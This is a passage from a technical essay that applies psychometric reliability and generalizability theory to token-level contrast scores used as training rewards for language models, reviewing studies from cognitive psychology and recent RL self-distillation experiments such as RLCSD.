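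Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo (1993), in *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences*, confirmed the paradox with explicit calculations and traced it to the observed variance, which is the sum of true variance and error variance. For a given effect and sample size, power depends on this sum, whereas reliability depends on the ratio of the two variances, as Zimmerman and Zumbo later put it. In their example, two tests with reliabilities of 0.096 and 0.904 have the same observed variance, and so the same power.

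In a simulation, they also raised reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 in two ways. If the true and error variances both start at 1, cutting the error variance to 0.25 lowers the observed variance from 2 to 1.25, and power rises. Raising the true variance to 4 instead gives the same reliability but increases the observed variance to 5, and power falls.

Humphreys (1993) complained in *Further comments on reliability and power of significance tests* that statisticians freely vary such quantities, which researchers usually can't do. This objection is fair and limits the practical use of the result, but it doesn't change the mathematics.

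### Evidence from cognitive tasks

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, measured how well seven well-known laboratory tasks rank individuals. They ran three studies, with 50, 62 and 42 students, and tested each student in two sessions three weeks apart. The first two studies included the Stroop task and the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring symbols above and below it that can conflict with it. Each session had 240 trials per condition on each of these two tasks. The main score was the average response time on conflicting trials minus the average on matching trials.

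| Score | Reliability, first study | Reliability, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker, matching trials | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Flanker, conflicting trials | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Flanker, difference | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Stroop, matching trials | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Stroop, conflicting trials | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Stroop, difference | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first flanker difference runs from 0.12 to 0.61. Still, every difference was less reliable than its parts. Across all seven tasks, the reliabilities of the main effects ranged from 0 to 0.82.

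One of the zeros came from the Navon task, which uses large letters made up of small ones. People respond faster to the large letter than to the small ones. This advantage was robust and about the same size in both sessions, but a student's advantage in the first session did not predict that student's advantage in the second.

A questionnaire about impulsiveness gave reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91 in the same samples, so the students themselves did not cause the poor reliabilities. The three-week gap between sessions did not explain much either, because most key measures still had poor reliability when Hedge and colleagues compared trials within a single session.

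The flanker results also show shared errors cancelling. In the first study, the errors had a standard deviation of 24 milliseconds on matching trials and 32 on conflicting ones. The error in the difference was only 15 milliseconds, whereas it would have been 40 if the two errors were unrelated. The errors in the two conditions must therefore correlate at about 0.9, presumably because a student who is slow on a particular day is slow on both kinds of trial.

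The subtraction removed even more of the true variance. Leaving practice effects aside, the published figures imply that students' true average times had standard deviations of about 40 and 45 milliseconds in the two conditions, while their true flanker effects had a standard deviation of only about 12 milliseconds. The difference was therefore more precise in milliseconds than either average time, but it ranked students less reliably.

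In *Reliability and statistical power*, Krajcsi (2026) calls these two ideas absolute reliability (the amount of noise) and relative reliability (the noise compared with the differences between people). Hedge and colleagues suggest that experimenters have, in effect, selected tasks for low relative reliability. A task becomes popular if nearly everyone shows the effect to a similar degree, because the average effect is then easy to detect in a small sample. The Stroop effect appeared in every attempt in a project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, which is a reason to expect small differences between people.

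The most reliable effect was a difference in error rates on the Navon task, with a reliability of 0.82, or 0.74 without one student who had an extreme score. People make few mistakes on matching trials, so this difference is mostly a count of mistakes on conflicting trials, and subtracting changes it little. It is an example of the unequal variances that Williams and Zimmerman had in mind. Hedge and colleagues do not recommend dropping the subtraction for response times, though. The raw times are more reliable partly because they rank people by general speed, which the task is not meant to measure.

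Low reliability also makes relationships between tasks harder to detect, because measurement error weakens the observed correlations. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and each measure has a reliability of 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.3. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a study would then need 84 participants instead of 29 to have the same chance of detecting the relationship.

### More trials and hierarchical models

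Rouder and Haaf (2019), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks*, replied that a task has no single reliability, because reliability depends on the number of trials. With L trials per condition, the variance of people's observed effects is

variance of true effects + 2 × variance of single trials / L

The second term shrinks as L grows. Rouder and Haaf drew random subsets of Hedge and colleagues' Stroop and flanker data, with 20 to 400 trials per condition, and reliability rose steadily with the number of trials.

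They proposed a hierarchical model that estimates the trial noise and the spread of true effects together, then pulls each person's estimate toward the group average to allow for the noise. To test it, they applied the model to a single block of Stroop data, with about 42 trials per condition, and compared its estimates with the results of all ten blocks. The typical error of the raw differences was 1.62 times that of the model's estimates.

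The size of the estimates improved more than their order. If everyone has the same number of equally noisy trials, a simple model of this kind pulls all the estimates toward the average by the same fraction, so the ranking doesn't change.

Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) reported in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* that such models mostly do not recover the true correlations between tasks, although Rouder and Haaf had hoped four years earlier that they would. In 24 existing tasks, trial noise was about eight times as large as the variation between people. If that ratio compares standard deviations, the formula above gives a reliability of 0.44 for 100 trials per condition and 0.65 for 240. Reaching 0.9 would take more than 1,100 trials per condition.

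In one example, realistic noise reduced a true correlation of 0.78 between two tasks to an observed 0.33. The standard correction for unreliability gave unstable results. When the true correlation was 0.80, corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. The hierarchical models removed the downward bias, but their estimates were still very imprecise. Rouder and colleagues see the models' advantage as making this uncertainty visible.

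Changing the task may improve reliability more than changing the analysis. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of the flanker, Simon and Stroop tasks that push people to process the conflicting information. With this change, a flanker task and a combined Simon and Stroop task reliably measured differences between people in under 100 trials.

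But better measurement may not produce the correlations that psychologists expected, because tasks that look alike may measure different things. In *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty …*, Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) conclude that noise does not explain why a general ability to control attention has been so hard to establish.

### Average shifts and single tokens

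In a contrast score, tokens correspond to people and the two prompts correspond to the two conditions. Finding that a positive prompt makes a model's responses safer or more accurate on average is like finding a Stroop effect, and it is weak evidence that the same pair of prompts can separate good tokens from bad ones.

Suppose true contrasts average 0.1 nats with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the average contrast would be nearly 50 standard errors above zero, so the prompts would clearly have an effect on average. But the reliability across tokens would be only 0.06. If one token had a true contrast of 0.15 and another 0.05, and the errors were normally distributed, the first would get the higher score only 64% of the time.

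Selecting prompts could make this worse, as selection did for cognitive tasks. Someone who tries several pairs of prompts and keeps the one with the most consistent effect will tend to favor a pair that changes all tokens' scores by similar amounts. If the training algorithm then subtracts the average score, it removes that consistent effect and trains on the remainder, which may be mostly error. A token reward needs prompts whose effects vary between tokens in a way that repeats when measured again.

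## What counts as measurement error in a language model's score

A language model that scores the same text twice after the same prompt gives nearly the same log-probabilities both times, whereas a person who takes a test twice usually gets two different scores. Correlating the model's two sets of token scores would therefore give a reliability close to 1, even for a badly chosen prompt.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a language model that marked 20 short answers against checklists twice and gave the same scores both times. The reliability was 1.000, but Zhu points out that it would have been 1.000 however well or badly the model marked.

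A true score is the average over all acceptable repetitions of a measurement. Rerunning the same computation is one kind of repetition, and the least informative kind for a language model.

### Rounding errors

The small differences that do appear come from rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. This matters in training because one program usually generates the rollouts and another recomputes their log-probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities even when they load identical weights. Programs can also round at different points. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) gives the example of two consecutive operations. One program may merge them and keep the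 intermediate result in 32 bits, while another stores it in 16 bits.

*Relax* (2026) measured the absolute difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The difference was 0.0122 nats in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and 0.0016 nats in FP16, which stores fractions with 10 binary digits instead of 7.

Pan and colleagues found an average shift of 0.083 nats for mathematical tokens, about seven times the BF16 figure. Variance grows with the square of the typical size, so a disagreement as large as the BF16 figure would make up about 2% of the variance in such scores. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that rounding is a minor source of error for single tokens.

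The errors add up over a long response. If they are independent and roughly normal, an error of 0.0122 nats per token gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 nats over 1,000 tokens. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch grew with response length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

Better software can remove the disagreement completely. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) gave both programs the same low-level code. They still rounded, but in the same way, so their probabilities for Qwen3-8B matched exactly. Using one program to compute both log-probabilities in a contrast score is a simpler way to avoid the mismatch.

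### Conditions that could have been different

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends classical test theory to measurements with several sources of error. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to ratings by language models. A researcher first chooses the object of measurement, meaning the things the scores should distinguish, and then lists the kinds of conditions that could acceptably have been different. Each kind of condition is called a facet, and a contrast score has at least four facets.

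| Facet | Example of an acceptable change |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | "Follow strict ethical guidelines" becomes "Keep to high ethical standards" |
| Hint | A different correct solution to the same problem |
| Scoring model | Another model, or another saved version (checkpoint) of the same model |
| Numerical precision | FP16 instead of BF16 |

Deciding which prompt variations are acceptable takes judgment. Kishore warns that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument rather than a rewording of the same one. The same applies to hints. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) varied the teacher's prompt and found that the type of extra information changed the token signal more than the prompt's length did. A final answer alone and a full solution are therefore probably different instruments, while two full solutions could be interchangeable.

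Pan and colleagues take hints from the model's other rollouts for the same question, but never from the rollout they are scoring. A model given a rollout as a hint assigns extremely high probability to every token in that rollout, which hides the differences between tokens.

Varying only the scoring model's training seed would miss part of the error that a different model would reveal. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied errors made by judges, which are language models that evaluate other models' responses. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had errors that correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

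The wording of a prompt can be a source of error even when training uses one wording throughout, as it normally does. The people who wrote the prompt wanted to reward ethical replies, and would have accepted another sentence with the same meaning. If a token's score depends on which sentence they wrote, that part of the score has nothing to do with ethics. With a single wording, the same error repeats whenever the same token comes up in the same context, although errors in different contexts may partly cancel.

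A researcher can also treat a facet as fixed, which means making no claim about other conditions. This gives higher reliability figures, as leaving out teachers and students did for the school districts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) gives this as the main reason agreement between raters on a single writing task is usually high. For contrast scores, high reliability with fixed wording supports only a claim about that exact pair of prompts.

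### Variance components

With wording as the only facet, each contrast score is a sum of four parts:

contrast score = overall mean + token effect + wording effect + token-by-wording effect

The token effect is how far a token's average score over all acceptable wordings lies above or below the overall mean. The wording effect is how much a particular wording raises or lowers the scores of all tokens. The token-by-wording effect is how much that wording changes one token's score beyond its effect on all tokens, and in practice it also includes rounding errors. The variances of these effects are the variance components.

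The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from the tokens when n wordings are averaged:

generalizability coefficient = token variance / (token variance + token-by-wording variance / n)

The first coefficient does not count the wording effect as error, because the effect leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. The effect still matters if training reinforces every token with a positive score, since a wording that raises all scores by 0.1 nats will push some of them above zero. Kishore describes a second measure, the dependability coefficient, that also counts this effect as error. If the training algorithm subtracts the average score, the wording effect disappears and the first coefficient is the relevant one.

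Estimating the wording effect requires more than a few wordings. Zhu simulated a judge that was perfectly consistent with any one wording but became more lenient or strict when the wording changed. The dependability coefficient averaged 0.865, whereas repeating one wording would have given 1. But each simulated study used only three wordings, and a tenth of the studies gave coefficients below 0.667 or above 0.988. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

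Kishore illustrates the method with 7,200 ratings simulated from variances chosen in advance, so the results are not evidence about real models. In the example, three models rate each of 120 written requests five times with each of four wordings. Repeated runs of the same model and wording agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74 once models and wordings counted as sources of error. Running one model with one wording five times raised the coefficient to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

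### A study with paraphrased prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to know how reliably a pair of opposing prompts scores 1,000 tokens. The researcher writes four templates with the same meaning, each with a positive and a negative version that differ in one word. The model then scores the same tokens eight times, once with each prompt, without needing to generate anything new. *H²SD* (2026) similarly compares two instructions by having a frozen model rescore an unchanged response under each.

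If the training method changes two things together, the study should too. When both prompts always share a template, as in Pan and colleagues' method, the study should change the template in both at once. That method takes its correct and wrong hints from different rollouts, so a study of hints should draw them separately.

As in the earlier token example, suppose the true contrasts have a variance of 0.04 and the choice of template adds an error with a variance of 0.02 to each log-probability. The errors in the two log-probabilities under the same template correlate at 0.6, so they partly cancel in the subtraction, and the contrast score has an error variance of 0.02 + 0.02 − 2 × 0.012 = 0.016.

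The researcher has to estimate these values from the scores. Contrast scores from two different templates share only the true contrasts, so their average covariance estimates the token variance, 0.04. The average variance of the scores within one template is 0.056. Subtracting 0.04 from this leaves 0.016, the token-by-wording variance.

| Contrast score | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
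| Both prompts from one template | 0.016 | 0.71 |
| Prompts from two different templates | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| Average over all four templates | 0.004 | 0.91 |

Pairing the prompts at random would give a reliability of 0.50, which is too low for a method that always uses matched pairs. The four positive and four negative prompts can form 16 pairs, but averaging all 16 gives exactly the same score as averaging the four matched pairs, because both equal the average positive log-probability minus the average negative one. Counting the 16 pairs as independent measurements would therefore greatly exaggerate the reliability.

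Suppose the correct hint and the wrong hint each add an independent error with variance 0.01. The coefficient for a single score falls to 0.04 / 0.076, or 0.53. Averaging over four templates with the same two hints raises it only to 0.63, because the error from the hints remains. Using new hints with each template would raise it to 0.82 with the same number of passes.

### Tokens, alternatives and whole responses

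So far the objects of measurement have been the tokens of a text. But rewarding a token during training makes it more probable relative to the alternatives at the same position. For the model to learn which token to choose, the score needs to distinguish between those alternatives. The probabilities at a position always add up to 1, so the positive prompt can't make all the alternatives more probable.

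Suppose the choice of token matters at one position in ten, and the true contrasts of the alternatives have a variance of 0.31 there and 0.01 at all other positions. The average variance is still 0.04, as before, and with an error variance of 0.016 everywhere, the reliability coefficient over the whole text is still 0.71. But it is 0.95 at the positions where the choice matters and 0.38 elsewhere. Measuring this takes no extra passes, because a model computes the probabilities of all tokens at a position at once.

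The objects can also be whole responses. The token scores are then summed, so small effects shared by all the tokens of a response become important. The table below is for responses of 200 tokens with the same variances per token, of which the shared part is only 0.001.

| Shared by all tokens in a response | Coefficient for tokens | Coefficient for responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.71 |
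| A small part of the error | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| A small part of the true contrast | 0.71 | 0.94 |

When a score is summed over 200 tokens, the variance from the independent errors is 200 times as large as for one token, while the variance from the shared error is 40,000 times as large. A wording that slightly favors formal language would barely affect the reliability of single-token scores, but it could dominate a comparison between a formal response and a casual one. Scores can therefore be reliable for tokens but not for responses, or the reverse.

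Reliability also depends on how much the things being scored differ. Zhu simulated a judge that got 4.72% of checklist items wrong and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and a standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), one safety rating had a generalizability coefficient of 0.60. The paper attributes this to the models varying too little, since nearly all scored close to the maximum, and not to disagreement between the raters.

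### Measured reliabilities

Scores of whole responses can be very stable when only the wording of the question changes. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) paraphrased each user's question three times and rescored the same responses with seven reward models, which are trained to rate response quality. The reliabilities ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

Those figures include differences between questions, which made up 45% of the variance for the reward model with a reliability of 0.95. If the paraphrases affected each response independently, the reliability for comparing responses to one question would be (0.55 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 0.91. That is still high, but it applies to single scores. The subtraction that produces a contrast score would remove much more of the variance.

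Changing the model has a much larger effect. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different developers the same instructions for rating 1,946 earnings-call transcripts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences the models agreed on between transcripts. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall, and 32.2% came from models reacting differently to particular transcripts.

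These averages imply a coefficient of 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2), or 0.52, for ranking transcripts with one model. Averaging the scores of all seven models would raise it to 0.88. Results varied widely by measure, though. Transcripts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment but only 4% of the variance in a measure for which the models had to count specific words, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. More precise instructions evidently did not make the models agree. Newer models disagreed less, but Boustanifar and Mansouri still found a substantial gap.

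Ignoring sources of measurement error such as the judge model and the wording makes results look too certain. In the safety and ideology applications in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for such sources.

Two studies have measured how well judges agree on differences. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared small language models before and after further training. Judges scored responses from both versions, and the difference between the scores was the estimated gain. When two judges estimated the same gain, the standard error of the gap between their estimates was a median of 0.451 times the value expected if the estimates were independent.

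For two equally precise judges, this ratio is the square root of 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their estimates. A ratio of 0.451 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.80. The median is taken over 1,152 comparisons, which share data and are far from independent.

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), five judges scored the work of flat and hierarchical AI agent teams on 43 products. Agreement on the scores themselves could be low, mainly because some judges gave higher scores overall than others. Subtracting one team's score from the other's for the same product cancels that tendency, and all five judges gave the flat teams a higher average score for utility. But this does not show that the judges agreed on which products had the largest differences between the teams.

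Neither result applies directly to contrast scores. Both studies subtracted one text's score from another's, but a contrast score is the difference between two scores of the same text, so more of the true variance is likely to cancel.

Agreement between models also does not reveal errors they share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate mathematics lessons from transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. The models agreed more with each other than with expert raters, so a study that varied only models and prompts would have counted much of their shared bias as true score.

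### The missing figures for token scores

No published study seems to give a reliability coefficient for token-level contrast scores. The closest is *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), which rescored the same 400 responses with three pairs of opposing prompts. The kinds of token most affected were broadly the same under each pair. But with all three pairs, the positive and negative prompts often shifted the same tokens' probabilities in the same direction, even when the prompts contained full correct and incorrect solutions. Those shared shifts cancel in a contrast score. The comparison does not show how closely an individual token's scores agree across pairs.

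Some evidence about the separate log-probabilities comes from *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), which compared prompts with the same meaning before multiple-choice questions. Rewording the prompt changed the log-probability of an answer option considerably more than that of other tokens. If this holds for reasoning tasks, errors from prompt wording may be largest on the tokens that state an answer. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats wording as a source of variance and averages its contrastive reward for each reasoning step over four prompt templates.

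Tests of token rewards are also less developed than tests of whole-response rewards. Benchmarks such as RewardBench check whether a reward model ranks responses in the order people preferred, but there seems to be no standard benchmark with correct labels for individual tokens. Some papers include their own checks. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) added a user profile, such as a preference for mornings, to a prompt and found that the log-probabilities changed mainly for tokens related to the profile.

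*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) tests whether a hint changes the probabilities where a rollout contains an error. It also scores the rollout with a matched placebo text and subtracts the result, which should cancel the effect of merely adding text to the prompt. A token score could still pass such a test on average and be unreliable for individual tokens.

More often, researchers train a model with each reward and compare the results. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) compares its token reward with two others this way. Such a comparison shows which method works better, but it can't separate the reward's reliability from its validity or from other features of the training.

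A reward's measured benefit can depend on whether methods are compared at equal training updates or equal generated tokens. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) covers 1,668 training runs on six models. Its main step-level reward rates each step by generating several continuations from it, so it is not a contrast score. On one small model, this reward beat GRPO for the same number of training updates but finished 14.3 percentage points behind when both methods could generate the same number of tokens. A test that used less compute, based on the training signal for each token, ranked the rewards in the same order as full training did. But it overestimated each reward's benefit by one to two percentage points, about as large as the gains it was meant to detect.

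## Training experiments that cancel or average out error

Several groups have trained models on contrast scores that should differ in how much error they contain. The most detailed comparisons are in RLCSD, Pan and colleagues' paper on their method of the same name. The paper doesn't use psychometric terms, but some of its experiments bear on whether error cancels when two scores share it and whether it averages out over repetitions.

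### From contrast score to training signal

For each question, the model in training generates eight rollouts, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. If all eight get the same mark, RLCSD skips the question. Otherwise, a frozen copy of the original model rescores every rollout with one correct hint and four wrong ones taken from failed rollouts for the same question. The template labels every hint a "Reference Solution" and its answer the "Correct final answer", so the scoring model isn't told when a hint is wrong.

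The contrast score adjusts the GRPO advantage instead of replacing it. If e is a token's contrast score,

adjustment = 0.5 × tanh(e / 1.3)

The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, which keeps the adjustment between −0.5 and 0.5. RLCSD ignores adjustments smaller than 0.02. It adds larger ones to the token's advantage, but sets the result to zero if the addition would change the advantage's sign.

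Most contrasts are small. Under these settings, an adjustment of 0.02 requires tanh(e / 1.3) = 0.04, or a contrast e of 0.052 nats. Between 70% and 80% of tokens fall below this. For those tokens, switching from the correct hint to the wrong ones changes the probability by about 5% at most. In a Qwen3-8B run with half the cutoff, 61% of tokens still fell below 0.026 nats.

The earlier token example assumed contrast scores with a standard deviation of 0.28 nats. If those scores were normally distributed, only about 15% of them would be within 0.052 nats of zero. Real scores evidently cluster much closer to zero, with a few large exceptions.

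Pan and colleagues regard the small contrasts as noise, but a small contrast can be precise, for example when a token is nearly certain under every hint. Their choice of cutoff barely affected accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 69.2% when 39% of tokens passed, 69.7% when 28% passed and 70.0% when 18% passed.

### Is a style shift error or bias?

Pan and colleagues added wrong hints because a correct hint alone mostly changed the style of the text. It shifted style tokens by 0.263 nats on average and task tokens, such as digits and operators, by only 0.083. They sorted the tokens by crude fixed rules, which counted punctuation and "the" as style and most other words as neither style nor task. Part of the gap may also arise because solutions often copy digits from the line before, which makes those digits easy to predict, and the probability of a nearly certain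 token can hardly rise.

*CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) contrasted correct and wrong answers to separate reasoning steps from filler. When Pan and colleagues later made the same contrast, the gap between style and task tokens became much smaller.

Whether the style shift counts as error depends on what changes between repetitions. If every correct hint makes "Wait" less probable, the shift is a bias and part of the true score. If the shift comes from one template, and another template would have been acceptable, it is a correlated error, because both hints share the template. Subtraction can remove the shift in either case.

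Removing a bias can make a score less reliable but a better reward. Suppose a one-sided score has a variance of 0.06 from a style shift that all hints share, 0.01 from correctness and 0.01 from the choice of hint. Its reliability is 0.07/0.08, or 0.88, but only an eighth of its variance comes from correctness. The score under a wrong hint has the same style shift, no information about correctness and its own hint error of 0.01. Subtracting it removes the style variance and leaves 0.01 from correctness and 0.02 from error. The resulting two-sided score has a reliability of only 0.33, but a third of its variance comes from correctness.

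Response lengths suggest that the real style shift is largely bias. Random errors would encourage "Wait" about as often as they discouraged it, so they should not steadily shorten a model's answers. But when Pan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, responses kept getting shorter with one-sided scores and did not with two-sided scores.

*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* describes the same shortening, and the opposite effect when training rewarded the tokens that a correct hint made less probable. In a version of Qwen3-4B without a separate reasoning mode, responses then grew from 3,800 to 9,300 tokens within 20 steps, while accuracy stayed at about 64%. Soon every response hit the length limit and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing the sign of the signal reversed the change in length, as one would expect from a bias, whereas random error would have remained random.

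### What an identical template does not cancel

*Can We Trust the Teacher?* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the same template for both hints cancels the style shift only if the template changes a token's probability by the same factor under each hint. Suppose the template lowers the log-probability of "Wait" by 0.20 nats with a correct hint but by only 0.05 nats with a wrong hint, because the mistaken solution makes the model's predictions less certain. After the subtraction, "Wait" still has a score of −0.15 that is unrelated to whether it was a good choice.

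The hints can also differ in style. In the main RLCSD experiments, the correct hint was a solution from the dataset, while the wrong hints were the model's own failed attempts. Any difference between the dataset's style and the model's would remain after the subtraction.

An experiment in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* suggests that this matters. The paper trained Qwen3-4B to sort words into groups of anagrams. All three versions used two-sided scores and the same single template, and differed only in the hints.

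| Hints | Length of reasoning after training |
|---|---|
| Model's own rollouts, including their reasoning | 12,800 tokens |
| Model's own rollouts, without their reasoning | 1,200 tokens |
| Dataset solution as correct hint, own rollout as wrong hint, both without reasoning | 600 tokens |

All three versions started at about 6,000 tokens. Even in the middle row, where both hints had the same format and source, the model's reasoning shrank to a fifth of its starting length. The subtraction therefore failed to cancel a large change in style.

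### One-sided and two-sided scores in training

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with one component of RLCSD changed at a time. They averaged the mathematics score over three competitions and the logic score over four sets of Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is lying.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Logic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 77.0 | 63.1 |
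| RLCSD | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| RLCSD with a one-sided score | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| RLCSD with one wrong hint instead of four | 76.8 | 64.4 |
| RLCSD with the scored rollout allowed as a hint | 76.8 | 63.7 |
| RLCSD without the outcome reward | 75.7 | 62.4 |
| RLCSD with adjusted and other tokens averaged together | 76.4 | 63.4 |

The last row is more about how much weight the adjusted tokens get than about error. RLCSD normally averages these tokens separately from the rest, so that the more numerous unadjusted tokens do not dilute their effect.

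Replacing the one-sided score with a two-sided one improved results by 3.6 points in mathematics and 6.7 in logic. The one-sided score did worse than GRPO on both, and it left the model worse at mathematics than before training. That fits a harmful bias better than random error, which should mostly slow learning. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of cancelling error, because a wrong hint also adds information about which tokens lead to mistakes.

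These differences are uncertain because three of the four logic sets have only 100 puzzles each, and the model answered each puzzle once. If the two sets of answers were independent, the difference between two logic averages would have a standard error of about 3 points. With that standard error, the 6.7-point gain from the two-sided score is fairly convincing, but the 3.8-point gain from using four wrong hints could easily be chance. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same puzzles.

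Across four models, RLCSD beat GRPO by 0.1 to 1.4 points on mathematics and by 3.3 to 7.4 points on logic. The mathematics advantage may not hold in other set-ups. When Li and colleagues reran RLCSD with Qwen3-4B on six mathematics tests, it averaged 65.2% accuracy with one attempt per problem, while their GRPO model averaged 64.8% over four attempts.

Pan and colleagues also added wrong hints to two earlier methods, with smaller gains. Zhao and colleagues' self-distillation method improved by 1.0 points on mathematics and 0.9 on logic. RLSD, which uses a one-sided score to scale the GRPO advantage up or down, improved by 1.4 points on mathematics and 0.1 on logic. RLSD could benefit less because it fades out the token score over the first 50 training steps.

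A shuffling experiment in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* is better evidence that the scores of individual tokens contain information. A model trained on two-sided scores alone, without an outcome reward, reached 85.5% training accuracy on the anagram task after 50 steps. Randomly shuffling the scores among the tokens of each response lowered this to 62.2%. Shuffling keeps the same scores but breaks the link between each score and its token, so it would have made no difference if the scores had been pure random error.

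In the same experiment, giving each block of 10 neighboring tokens its average score slowed learning slightly, and giving the whole response one average score stopped learning altogether. Averaging reduces random error, so the slowdown with short blocks suggests that error was not the main problem, that neighboring tokens did not have similar true scores, or both.

### Averaging over hints

Averaging repeated measurements of the same token avoids mixing it with its neighbors. The standard way to predict the benefit is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If a single measurement has a reliability of R, the average of n measurements has

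reliability of the average = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

The formula assumes that the measurements have the same true score and that their errors are uncorrelated and equally large. Averaging n measurements then leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the error variance by n. If a contrast score has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four such scores, each with new hints on both sides, has a reliability of 2 / 2.5, or 0.8.

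RLCSD averages only over wrong hints, which helps less. In the earlier example, the difference between two scores with reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8 had a true variance of 0.2, and each score added 0.1 of error variance. Averaging over four wrong hints reduces the error variance on their side to 0.025, so the reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.2/0.325, or 0.62. The 0.1 from the correct hint remains however many wrong hints are used, so the reliability cannot exceed 0.2/0.3, or 0.67.

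| Correct hints | Wrong hints | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 1 | Infinitely many | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 |

Using two hints on each side works as well as using infinitely many on one side, and it takes four passes of the scoring model, compared with five for RLCSD.

Pan and colleagues concentrate on the wrong hints because mistakes tend to vary more than correct solutions do. If the wrong hints caused 80% of the error variance in the example, averaging over four of them would raise the reliability to 0.71, and adding more could raise it to at most 0.83.

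The supply of wrong hints is limited, though, and RLCSD draws them independently from the failed rollouts, so it can pick the same one twice. If four are available, four draws contain fewer than three different hints on average, and averaging them is only as precise as averaging 2.3 separate hints. When several failed rollouts make the same mistake, their errors are also correlated, so averaging helps even less.

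In training, the gains from more hints did get smaller. Qwen3-8B scored 66.9% on the 2025 AIME with one wrong hint, 68.9% with two and 69.7% with four. But this test has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each one 12 times, so going from two hints to four added only three correct answers out of 360. GRPO also scored 69.7% on this test in the main comparison.

With four wrong hints instead of one, the share of tokens above the 0.052 cutoff fell from 32.7% to 28.2%. Averaging out error would lower the share, but so would a loss of true variance.

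Better accuracy also does not prove better reliability, because four wrong hints cover more kinds of mistake than one, which changes what the score measures. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* found that simple statistics of the token signal, such as its average strength, did not predict how well a model performed after training.

Correlating two sets of scores made with separate hints would test reliability directly and take very little time. With Qwen3-4B, an RLCSD training step took 892 seconds on average, and computing the hinted log-probabilities took 14 of those seconds.

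### Wrong signs and averaged probabilities

Pan and colleagues came closer to measuring error by checking the sign of each rollout's average contrast score, which should be positive only for correct rollouts. With one randomly chosen wrong hint, 98.9% of correct rollouts had a positive average. Among wrong rollouts, 51% had a positive average when a language model picked the least similar failed rollout as the hint, and fewer than 8% did with several randomly chosen hints.

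This drop exaggerates the benefit of averaging because it compares the worst available single hint with ordinary ones. A single random hint would presumably have given a figure in between.

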